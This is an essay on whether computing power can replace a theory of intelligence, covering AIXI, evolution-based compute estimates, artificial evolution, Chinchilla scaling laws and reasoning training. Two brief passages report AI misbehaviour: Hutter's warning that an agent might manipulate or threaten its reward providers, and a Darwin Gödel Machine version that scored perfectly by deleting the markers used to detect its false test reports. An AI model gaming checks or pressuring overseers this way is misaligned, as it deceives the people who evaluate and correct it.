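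General intelligence is especially hard to test for in a search this large because so many candidates can pass for the wrong reason. An exam of 35 questions with four options each has 4³⁵ = 2⁷⁰ possible answer sheets, so if 10²¹ programs answered at random, we should expect about one to get full marks. A longer exam would rule out lucky guesses but not programs that exploit a mistake in the marking software. A program that does only this is probably much shorter than an intelligent one, so an exhaustive search that starts with the shortest programs would find it first. The test therefore has to be nearly free of loopholes.

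Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a general measure of intelligence: the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. It would be an ideal test of success, but nobody can compute it. A tester would have to pick a finite sample of environments, which would reintroduce human judgment.

An agent also needs a world to learn from and a source of reward. Hutter (2012) says that a robot controlled by AIXI would at first need a teacher, because it would start with no knowledge and run out of battery. A robot works normally until the battery is almost empty and then stops, so it gets no chance to learn from the mistake. He also warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who provide it.

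The no free lunch theorems, which may seem to rule out a general learner, include one for labelling items, stated in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, no learner does better than guessing on items it hasn't seen. With two labels, every learner is wrong on those items half the time, because whatever it has seen, half of the remaining assignments give an unseen item one label and half give it the other.

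The no free lunch theorem's assumption makes nearly every problem random noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a bound that implies at most one string in 512 can be described in at least ten fewer bits than it contains. The theorem therefore averages over worlds in which past observations almost never help predict the future. In a world with simple regularities, the bias a learner needs can be just a preference for short programs, which contains no theory of intelligence.

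### Objections to AIXI as an existence proof

AIXI is supposed to show that computing power can replace a theory of how minds work. One objection is that an agent nobody can compute doesn't show this. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but Young cites a finding by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation has any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. A better reply is to use Levin search and AIXItl as the examples, because they require only a finite amount of computation. They have weaker guarantees, which are only that they will match the best program within a size limit, but that is enough for the argument if a generally intelligent program exists.

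The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that, for prediction, the choice matters only when there is little data, and that feeding in existing knowledge first largely removes the problem.

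This reply fails for agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs reference machines on which AIXI gives great weight to the hypothesis that any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a little reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that the hypothesis is false. If the policy predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI does worse than random guessing. On a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

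Extra exploration helps: Leike and Hutter describe a variant of AIXI by Tor Lattimore whose average reward eventually approaches the best possible, whichever reference machine it uses, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Young instead spreads the initial weight over all reference machines and lets training data shift it towards those that predict well, but somebody still has to choose the initial weights. It seems that people must supply either a sensible machine or a lot of data. An ordinary programming language would probably work as the machine, since the bad machines are very contrived, although nobody has found a formal definition that excludes them.

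AIXI is also defined as if it were outside its environment. Its hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes fixing this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Agents with access to it can consider the possibility that their environment contains similar agents. This solves the problem in theory, but requires another idealised component. A search for programs that pass a test in a realistic world avoids the problem, because the test would eliminate candidates that wreck their own hardware.

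### The price of searching without guidance

These procedures give the simplest measure of how much computing power an insight can replace. If an insight supplies n bits of the program, the search has n fewer bits to find, so searching without the insight takes 2ⁿ times as much computation. Ten bits multiply the computation by about a thousand, and 100 bits by about 10³⁰. Data can also supply the insight. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from past data equals the amount of information that the data share with the solution. They add that a system with no penalty for time does not need to learn, because it can solve every checkable problem by brute force.

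Hutter devised a universal search that is at most five times slower than any provably correct program, but Trevisan points out that its start-up time is exponential in the length of the program and its proof. Trevisan also shows that a universal search whose slowdown grew only polynomially with program length would imply P = NP, the unproved statement that every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Any solvable puzzle has a short program that simply contains the solution and prints it, and such a search would find that program quickly.

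In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. The conjecture held that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and that the disproof is an algorithm that takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time. P = NP therefore remains open. The result doesn't obviously help a search for programs. The algorithm's running time depends on the number of variables in a logical formula, and a formula that describes a million-step test needs variables for the steps as well as for the 70 bits of the program.

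Most practical problems have structure that makes them much easier than the worst case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, a standard hard problem. It reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Genewein and colleagues say that just giving brute-force search more computing power fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, and that the gains come from searching more efficiently. One approximation of AIXI searches much more efficiently than brute force by considering a restricted set of models and sampling possible futures. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules or any other knowledge of the games.

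A test that gives partial credit can shorten the search even more. Guessing a 70-bit password takes up to 2⁷⁰ attempts if the lock shows only whether the whole password is right, but about 70 if it shows how many bits are correct. Evolution gets some partial credit, because a slightly better organism tends to leave more offspring, and gradient descent gets far more information from each test.

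## Evolution as proof that blind search can produce intelligence

As far as anyone knows, natural selection is the only process that has produced general intelligence where none existed before, and it did so without trying every possible genome. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would only be enough to test every string of about 133 bits. A human genome is vastly longer, so evolution must have relied heavily on selection favoring small improvements.

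The argument from evolution to general AI has three premises:

1. Evolution had no insight into how minds work.
2. Evolution produced general intelligence.
3. A computer can run a comparable process.

If all three are true, enough computing power will produce general AI even if nobody understands intelligence. Most of the dispute is about what "comparable" has to mean.

Chalmers argues more briefly that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it within centuries. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate. Chalmers thinks the argument survives these replies, but the one about luck deserves more attention than he gives it.

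Shulman and Bostrom point out that people draw two different conclusions from the evolution of intelligence. The first is that building intelligence can't be terribly hard, since evolution produced it without foresight, so engineers will probably find some way to do it. This needs a separate reason to think that engineers are good at such problems, and anyone confident enough about the engineers doesn't need to mention evolution. The second is that a fast enough computer could rerun the search. Only the second is an argument about computing power, and its value depends on how much computing power a rerun would take.

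### How much computing evolution did

Cotra's 2020 forecasting report contains the best-known estimate, the evolution anchor. It multiplies the time since animals first had neurons by the rate at which all their nervous systems together computed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces the derivation:

- Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds.
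- About 10²¹ nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any moment. If the nervous system of each performs 10⁴ FLOP/s, together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
- The total is 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The worms contribute the most computation because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' total, and for most of history there were far fewer people. By this estimate, the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 equal a hundredth of a second of evolution. Either the training was very efficient or most of evolution's computation did little to produce intelligence, and probably both are true.

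Shulman and Bostrom instead started with 10¹⁹ insects. They gave each one 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, which is deliberately high, and multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. They estimated that simulating those 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years within one year would require a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The low end looks like a mistake, since their own inputs give about 10³⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying these speeds by 3 × 10⁷, roughly the number of seconds in a year, gives totals like Cotra's.

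| Estimate | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP | Years to reach it from 10²⁷ at recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, nematodes | about 30 | 10⁴¹ | 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very abstract neurons | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 26 |
| The same, simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 31 |
| The same, electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 37 |
| The same, neurons divided into many compartments | 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 44 |

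Companies rarely publish how much compute their largest training runs use, so the starting point of 10²⁷ FLOP is an estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3 at about 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and cites the research group Epoch's finding that training compute has since grown 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth gives 2 × 10²⁶, so 10²⁷ is a slightly generous round figure for late 2026. At that rate, each tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years, and Cotra's anchor is fourteen tenfold increases away.

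This calculation is not a forecast, because the recent growth came partly from companies spending more and training for longer, and neither can continue for 25 years at anything like this pace. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. If that were the only source of growth, closing the gap would take 94 years. They concluded that simply rerunning evolution would be out of reach even after another century of such progress.

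### Whether Earth got lucky

All of these totals assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. But every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rarely that happens. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would be true both in a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and in one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. If the rate were one in a million, a rerun would need a million planets on average, and Cotra's 10⁴¹ would become 10⁴⁷.

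Philosophers have not settled how much people can learn from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom use an example in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some group. If the coin landed heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you check your room number, so the two factors cancel and you should think heads and tails equally likely.

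Adding the self-indication assumption makes the luck objection almost disappear. A universe where intelligence evolves easily has vastly more observers like us, so the assumption favours it by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh nearly any evidence from biology. It's reasonable to distrust this, because the same assumption also makes a person certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, as long as they initially gave that any probability.

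Under self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved doesn't show how hard that was, so the evidence has to come from facts that observers were not bound to find, such as intelligence in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses developed good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the nervous system itself, which happened only once, or to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. An octopus's brain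 may also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence.

The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require hundreds of hard steps, meaning steps so improbable that each would usually take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If intelligence required n such steps in sequence, the chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared after about 80 percent of that period, with roughly a billion years left. Of the planets where intelligence evolves at all, a fraction 0.8ⁿ would have it this early. That fraction is an unremarkable 21 percent for seven steps, but about two in ten billion for a hundred.

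We can learn very little from this method about how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom use Hanson's example of people who have one hour to pick five locks, where we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours. The physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from when we appeared. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the habitable lifetime of a planet. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier, so he thought it was probably much longer.

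AI training provides evidence without this selection effect, because nobody's existence depended on whether language models would work. But those models learned from text that evolved minds had written, so their success is weak evidence of how often evolution would succeed from scratch. The objection doesn't rule out producing intelligence by evolution, but it does mean that 10⁴¹ could be much too low, even if Cotra's count of the worms is accurate.

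### Simulating the world, and skipping most of it

A nervous system responds to its surroundings, so simulating evolution means computing those too. Sempere objects that the anchor includes only neurons, although a Go program, for example, also has to keep track of the board. He estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If all the worms shared one such world, the added computation would be negligible, but if each worm had its own, the world would take 50 million times as much computation as the worm's nervous system, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be, and it's hard to see how anyone could know without trying.

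Robots could use the real world instead, where physics doesn't have to be simulated. But they couldn't run faster than real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating the important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years. Their better answer to the objection is that a realistic world is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence. AI programs already work in abstract worlds, such as games and symbolic mathematics, that take little computing power to simulate. A programmer could design a world that rewards reasoning and general problem-solving instead of fast instincts or sharp eyesight.

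A breeder could also reduce the computation spent on brains. Much of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Cleverer animals often lost out because their brains needed more food or took longer to mature, and in very dangerous places they died before they could benefit from learning. The same lethal mutations kept appearing. A breeder could avoid much of this waste and set tests that get harder gradually, so that the population doesn't get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these. The gap to Cotra's anchor is 14 orders of magnitude, so the savings could be far more than enough or far too small. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that they would be large enough.

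Every item on the list reduces the computation needed through a design choice, as do Kokotajlo's suggestions for his simulated planet. If a breeder cut the computation by fourteen orders of magnitude this way, much of the success would come from the design of the world and the tests.

### Yudkowsky's case against the number

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thinks that estimates of evolution's total computation are useless for dating general AI, however carefully they are calculated. In one of the paper's mostly imaginary conversations, set around 2006, someone on the internet puts the total at about 10⁴³ operations and concludes that general AI isn't coming soon. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph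 only for the first of these. Knowledge mostly accumulates, so the computing power needed falls over time, and an estimate of what people would need if they knew nothing about minds will predictably be too high.

Yudkowsky compares the estimate to an argument from electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects general AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. The comparison goes a bit too far, since computation is much more closely related to what a mind can do than energy is. But he is right that engineers may need a very different amount of computation from the amount evolution used.

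The natural defence of the anchor is to treat it as an upper bound. If rerunning evolution would work with 10⁴¹ FLOP, then general AI needs at most that much, whatever people discover later. Yudkowsky objects to a similar defence of Cotra's estimates for neural networks because the imagined design might not work at all. That objection is much weaker for evolution, which has worked at least once. So the upper bound seems legitimate, although bad luck in the rerun or a simulated world that takes a lot of computation could raise it. It gives a date by which enough computing power for general AI should be affordable if growth continues, but leaves open how much earlier somebody might find a method that needs less.

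The record since 2020 supports Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch's figures show gains of about 200 percent a year. This was the largest error in her forecast, which centred on the 2050s. But Yudkowsky also expected researchers to switch to a different kind of method before then, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they have not done so. Knowledge has quickly reduced the computing power that the existing approach needs, and so far forecasters have been able to measure the effect.

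### What artificial evolution has produced

Programmers have run evolution on computers for decades. In 2018 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed this work and found that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human intervention. He blamed the amount of computing required. If a full rerun of evolution takes anything like 10⁴¹ FLOP, this failure is about what we should expect, so it's weak evidence against the argument from evolution.

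One of the purest attempts came two years later from researchers at Google. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started with empty programs and inserted, removed or altered simple mathematical instructions at random. It scored each program by how well it learned to classify small images. The search rediscovered linear models, and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. The mutations were blind, because they used no knowledge of how learning works. But people had supplied the list of instructions, the labelled images, and a template with separate sections for setup, prediction and learning. Even within this template, good programs for trivial tasks could be as rare as one in 10¹², and in the end the search found mostly techniques that researchers already knew.

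In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues used evolution to search for better ways to train agents that learn by trial and error. Their search varied only the formula that measures an agent's error. The formula could hold at most about 100 bits of information, while the human-written code around it probably ran to thousands of lines. In one run the search settled on temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects each prediction using the next one. The designers had made sure that their language for writing formulas could express existing methods, which makes this result less impressive.

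Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have gone further by removing the scoring rule. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes their simulated worlds, including a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with 10,000 agents. A small neural network controls each agent. Agents that find enough food and water can reproduce, and random mutations alter their offspring's networks. Nothing else changes the networks, and agents receive no signal about how well they are doing.

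The researchers varied the agents' senses and the size of the world. When food was far from water, agents with better senses, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to make long trips between the two. Better senses also affected whether the agents evolved to fight over resources. In small worlds, useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished after an early accident or a harmful mutation. Larger populations could survive such setbacks.

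Blind mutation found the network settings that produced the journeys, but the researchers supplied the compass, the possible actions and the rules of reproduction. They also made long journeys worthwhile by putting food far from water. Removing the explicit goal therefore moved much of the design into the environment. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says the aim is to learn what conditions different behaviours need, and he doesn't expect a new way of engineering AI in the near term. The scale is also tiny, since Cotra's worms outnumber even tens of thousands of agents by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

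The most useful evolutionary programs since 2025 no longer use blind mutation. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model reads earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps promising ones to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Results got worse when DeepMind's researchers removed the evolutionary loop, and also when they used only a small language model. Selection clearly contributed, but so did what the model had learned about programming from human code.

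The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and others built in 2025, applies the same idea to a program that writes software. The program edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on real programming problems. The system keeps weaker versions because their descendants sometimes turn out better. Over one run, the share of problems solved on a standard test rose from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so evolution improved the tools and procedures around it. Gradient descent had already produced most of the ability. In one experiment meant to stop the program from falsely reporting that it had run tests, a version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports.

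ShinkaEvolve, a later system from the company Sakana AI, suggests how much informed mutations can shorten a search. It found a record-setting way to pack 26 circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs. AutoML-Zero worked on a different problem, so the comparison is loose, but 150 attempts is far fewer than a search would need if good programs were as rare as one in 10¹².

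## How much design today's large models contain

Large neural networks are the main real test of whether a little design and a great deal of computing power can produce general AI. Their developers don't mutate programs blindly, but they don't start from a theory of how a mind works either. Companies now publish little about their best models, but *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes almost every choice behind Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model.

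### What people specify

Chinchilla is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of 8,192 numbers. These lists pass through 80 layers. In each layer, 64 attention heads calculate how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mix in information from the relevant ones. Another block of units then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token.

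| Ingredient | What the developers chose for Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser | A rule for cutting text into tokens, adjusted from an earlier model's because this helped with mathematics and chemistry |
| Architecture | A transformer with 80 layers and 70 billion weights |
| Loss function | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token that really came next |
| Optimiser | AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the size of the step for each weight |
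| Schedule | Steps that shrink tenfold over the run, and batches of 1.5 million tokens, later 3 million |
| Data | 1.4 trillion tokens: 55 percent from two web collections, 30 percent from books, 10 percent from news, 4 percent from code and 1 percent from Wikipedia |

Training repeats a short loop several hundred thousand times. The program takes a batch of text, runs the network to predict each token, and computes the loss. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 25 percent, the loss is about 1.4, and at 1 percent it is about 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts all 70 billion weights slightly to lower the average loss.

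The people who hoped to write a seed AI expected to supply much more than Chinchilla's developers did, starting with hand-written symbols. Chinchilla's developers wrote no symbols, facts or steps of reasoning, and they made many design choices by experiment. For example, a network trained with AdamW overtakes one trained with the older optimiser Adam only about 80 percent of the way through a run. If the learning-rate schedule assumes a run more than 25 percent longer than the real one, the result is clearly worse. Developers can discover such facts without a theory of intelligence, though the experiments cost money.

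The training text is by far the largest ingredient. A training program of a few thousand lines is well under a megabyte, while Chinchilla was trained on about 5.5 million megabytes of text. If a design is whatever people specify before the computation starts, the text makes up nearly all of Chinchilla's design by volume. The people who wrote the text weren't trying to build a mind, so their contribution is very different from a theory of intelligence. But the text contains much of what people have worked out over the centuries, and the same program and hardware would have produced nothing of interest without it.

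Developers of later models added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that choosing data for the first stage of training (pre-training) was easy because developers used everything. For reinforcement learning, people have to choose which tasks to build, and he had heard that every company has teams producing new ones. He suspects that they often take their ideas from the tests on which they want the model to score well. So the leading models of 2026 probably contain more deliberate design than Chinchilla did.

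### What training finds

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes how a network picks up language as its error falls. Gwern measures this error in bits per character, roughly the information the network still lacks about each next character. Random guessing leaves 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people reach about 0.7.

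The later gains look tiny. A network that learns to call Janelle "she", instead of choosing between "he" and "she" at random, improves its average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern argues that the last fractions of a bit are nonetheless the most valuable, because by then the network has learned everything easy. To improve further, it has to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, or keep track of which characters are still alive. Similarly, a network can memorise some sums, but the internet contains too many to memorise, so at some point a general method of adding, which no developer has to write, takes up less room than a list of sums.

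Gwern admits that the argument that predicting text well enough requires intelligence once seemed too much like a magic trick. A network that predicted text as well as people do would have to be intelligent in some sense, as AIXI would be, but this doesn't show that anyone can afford to train it. To show that, we need to know how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

### What the scaling law predicts

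Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The fitted constants were E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285.

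The formula gives a prediction about Chinchilla and Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The two models used roughly the same compute because Gopher had four times as many weights but was trained on much less text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
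| Loss from limited text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted total, including E | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Chinchilla should therefore predict text slightly better than Gopher, despite being much smaller, with the typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token rising from about 14.0 to 14.6 percent. The gap was wider on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. The formula correctly predicted which model would be better, but it could not predict their exam scores.

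This improvement came from a better design decision, since the compute was about the same. A 2020 scaling study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Kaplan's group had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of the run and found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. By their formula, a model of Gopher's size would have needed about twice as much text, and therefore compute, to match Chinchilla.

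The original constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. One of Chinchilla's developers later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these, the formula still predicts that Chinchilla beats Gopher, but the floor E is 0.12 higher, more than twice the originally predicted gap between the two models. A correction of that size is a reason not to treat E as a precise measurement of how predictable human language is.

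Compute has diminishing returns under either version. Halving both avoidable losses takes roughly 90 times as much compute with the original constants and roughly 50 times as much with the corrected ones.

The constants also depend on the model's design and training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to C4, a different collection of web text, and got E = 1.87 with both exponents at 0.353. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied it to models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. For a given amount of compute, these models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training text as Chinchilla's rule prescribes and a correspondingly smaller network. Even for ordinary transformers, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that predictions get worse the further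 they go beyond the compute of the fitted runs.

Developers often have good reasons to ignore the recommended balance. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that balance minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with many users may prefer a small model trained on far more text because it costs less to run. A scaling law is very useful to someone who already has a design and wants to know how far extra compute will lower its loss. It can't predict how well an untried design will perform, or what loss a model would need to reach to count as general AI.

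### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect general methods to do best. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve results. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, vastly more of it becomes available. Built-in knowledge helps at first but later limits progress, because it complicates the program and makes extra computation harder to use. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

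Most of his evidence comes from four fields. In chess, and later in Go, programs that relied on search or learning overtook programs built on human knowledge of the game. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but now use neural networks instead.

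I think Sutton is right about what these cases have in common, but they don't show that computation was enough. Go programs also had to learn to judge positions, and speech recognition needed a new kind of statistical model. Sutton largely acknowledges this when he writes that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once people find an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it's the easiest way to do well on all the data. The main evidence was GPT-3, which used an architecture from 2018 and had no component built for learning new tasks, yet could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern thinks that transformers mostly improved efficiency, and that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too with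 more computing power. If so, computing power could have substituted even for the invention of the transformer.

Gwern attributes a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind. Under it, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one by one, roughly as if rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module, though each module may then improve with scale. Both this hypothesis and the stronger one require a design, but they differ on whether one good architecture is enough.

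In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights but not what the resulting numbers do. The description is accurate for the weights but less accurate for the choices in the table above. People made those choices with great care, and they can change them if the resulting model is disappointing.

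### Where more of the same was not enough

Developers changed how they trained models to improve reasoning. Chinchilla's exam results had given an early hint of weakness in this area. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Four bad results out of 57 could easily be chance. Still, predicting text is an indirect way to learn mathematics, because a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts.

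Reasoning training takes a model that has already learned from text and adds a second loop. Sutskever describes the basic version, which he believes OpenAI used for o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek for R1:

1. People supply a problem and a way to grade answers.
2. The model writes out a long attempt, perhaps thousands of steps, and then gives a solution.
3. The grader scores only the solution.
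4. The training program applies that score to every step, which makes the steps of successful attempts more likely in future.

The model learns from an attempt only after finishing it, and it gets no partial credit. A network with random weights would almost never solve a hard problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Pre-training makes some attempts succeed, and the model can then improve through more computation.

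Sutskever wants to give partial credit with a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks a value function would make training more efficient, but that anything it can do is also possible without it, "just more slowly". If he's right, the value function is an insight that more compute could replace.

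Reasoning training counts against the idea that developers could simply train larger networks on text, but it doesn't clearly refute the strong scaling hypothesis. Developers had to add an objective, a supply of problems and a grader, and Sutskever doubts that o1 took an unusual amount of compute. Yet in a 2020 essay, Gwern had already speculated about a transformer, a hundred times larger, serving as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, including coding. A note added to the essay in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes". The developers also added little design. They didn't write down how to reason, so Sutton can count reasoning training as another success for learning.

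The hand-made tasks fit his view less well. People chose mathematics and programming partly because computers can grade the answers, and the models improved enormously at both. The AI researcher Yann LeCun once compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Sutskever says, based on what people post online, that companies now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on prediction.

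### What the models can do in late 2026

This mixture of text prediction, reinforcement learning and long computation at the time of use has greatly advanced AI. In October 2026, AI models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which had been open for about 25 years. The same month, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026) listed Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, among those that OpenAI had proved in internal experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed critical security holes that models had found in PHP, a programming language used across the web, and that people had apparently missed for twenty years.

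Progress on long software tasks has mattered just as much commercially. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, presenting it as a new standard for coding and long-running problem-solving. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of general AI that he personally thought "we're there".

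Brockman has an obvious interest in saying so, but his view is no longer eccentric. Researchers clearly didn't need a theory of intelligence to build AI that could solve research problems in mathematics that specialists had failed to solve. It's less clear whether current methods are also enough for the rest of the intellectual work that people do.

### Whether another idea is needed

Richard Sutton doesn't think today's large language models contain a workable design for general AI. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* presents him as regarding them as a dead end, and the host summarizes the case as being that they can't learn on the job. A new employee learns from mistakes for years, whereas a model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends. By this argument, developers will need a new architecture for continual learning however much they scale current models, and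 an agent with that architecture would need no separate training phase.

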